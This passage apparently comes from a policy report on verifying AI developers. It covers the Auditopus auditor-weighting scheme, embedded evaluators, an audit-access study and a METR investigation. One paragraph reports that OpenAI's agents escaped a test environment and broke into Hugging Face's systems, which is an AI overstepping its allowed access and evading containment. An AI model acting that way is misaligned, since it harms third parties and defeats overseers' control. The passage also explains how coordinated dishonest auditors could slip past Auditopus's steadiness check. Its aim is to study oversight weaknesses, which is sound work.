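Discarding unusual reports is a poor remedy. An honest hospital that mostly treats one group will also have unusual numbers, and the audit needs its data to represent everyone. Auditopus instead compares each auditor with its own past:

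1. The audit takes place in rounds, with a fixed number of test cases per auditor in each round. This limits how much any one auditor can add.
2. An honest auditor draws its cases from the same set every time, so its results stay fairly steady.
3. The simulated attacker keeps adjusting its numbers to cancel the gap that the honest auditors are finding.
4. Each honest auditor gives less weight to reports that don't fit the sender's earlier ones.

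When 23% of the auditors were dishonest, Auditopus's error in estimating the gap stayed between 2 and 5 points, compared with up to 26 for standard methods of filtering out bad reports. Even when 49% were dishonest, it never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. Models close to the limit were the hardest to judge, because a small error could change the verdict.

These results assume that every dishonest auditor works with the company, but that dishonest auditors don't share test cases, numbers or strategies with each other. The assumption rules out one operator running several dishonest auditors. Auditopus admits only approved auditors with known identities, which stops one auditor from joining under many names, but five approved firms could still have the same owner.

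The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the first. If the company is in contact with every dishonest auditor, it can coordinate them itself. In the loan example, it could ask five auditors to each report ten false approvals per round for ten rounds. Together they would add the same 500 false approvals, but Auditopus checks for unsteady numbers, and each auditor's would look steady. The threat model leaves out such attacks, so the 49% figure is little evidence of how many coordinated liars the system could tolerate.

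A similar system for compute would need a different test of the auditors' honesty. A developer's computing use can jump when a training run starts and fall when it ends, so even honest auditors would report unsteady figures. It would be safer to have two auditors measure some of the same chips and compare their figures, provided neither knew which chips overlapped.

### Evaluators inside the company

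In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). An embedded evaluator could compare declared training runs with what the engineers are working on, and might notice a busy cluster that appears in no report. But the developer would control the evaluator's building pass, computer accounts and daily contacts. After a year among the same colleagues, the evaluator may find it harder to accuse them, or may want to work for the developer.

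In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) contrast a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal with many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. To test how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, they used small neural networks as simulated auditors and varied their computing power, their number of test questions, and their access to the model's internal calculations.

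| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measuring a gap between two groups | More questions and more computing power |
| Detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's answer for its answer to another question | Access to internal calculations, especially the early ones |
| Detecting lies by a language model | One particular layer of internal calculations, with modest help from the other resources |

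The second task is the closest to collusion, because the developer falsifies evidence. The result supports using embedded evaluators, who can more easily get that access. But Goyal and colleagues used 1,500 small classifiers they had trained themselves, which were far simpler than a frontier model, and they knew the internal readings were genuine. An evaluator who receives readings from the developer's machines would need attestation or some other reason to believe them.

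Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation showed how much a developer can limit outside evaluators, even when they work on its premises. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. These conditions would have made it easier for OpenAI to hide something, though they don't show that it did.

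METR, the nonprofit that carried out the investigation, also depended on OpenAI for computing. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. A ban on success fees doesn't address this kind of support. If the developer decides how much free computing an investigator gets, it also influences how thorough the investigation can be. A central pool modelled on the Gujarat trial would have to pay for computing as well as salaries.

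The rules for embedded evaluators could borrow other features of that trial. An outside body could choose the evaluators, pay them and move them to another company before they become too close to their hosts. Independent auditors could then repeat a sample of their checks. The evaluators would see more secrets each time they moved, so developers would probably demand strict confidentiality, and the evaluators would need a clear exception for reporting violations.

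### One contractor for two companies

Two audits can be wrong in the same way even if nobody lies or colludes. The security company Irregular ran tests for both Meta and Google. If its test environment or scoring method contained a mistake, both companies could receive misleading results. A regulator that treated the two results as independent would count one contractor's method twice. A second contractor would help only if it used different tools, just as a second signer helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flawed software.

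METR's investigation had a similar weakness, because it used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to miss a certain kind of behaviour, the one analysing the evidence might miss it too. Investigators could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, but they would have to show that company the evidence, which may include the first developer's secrets.
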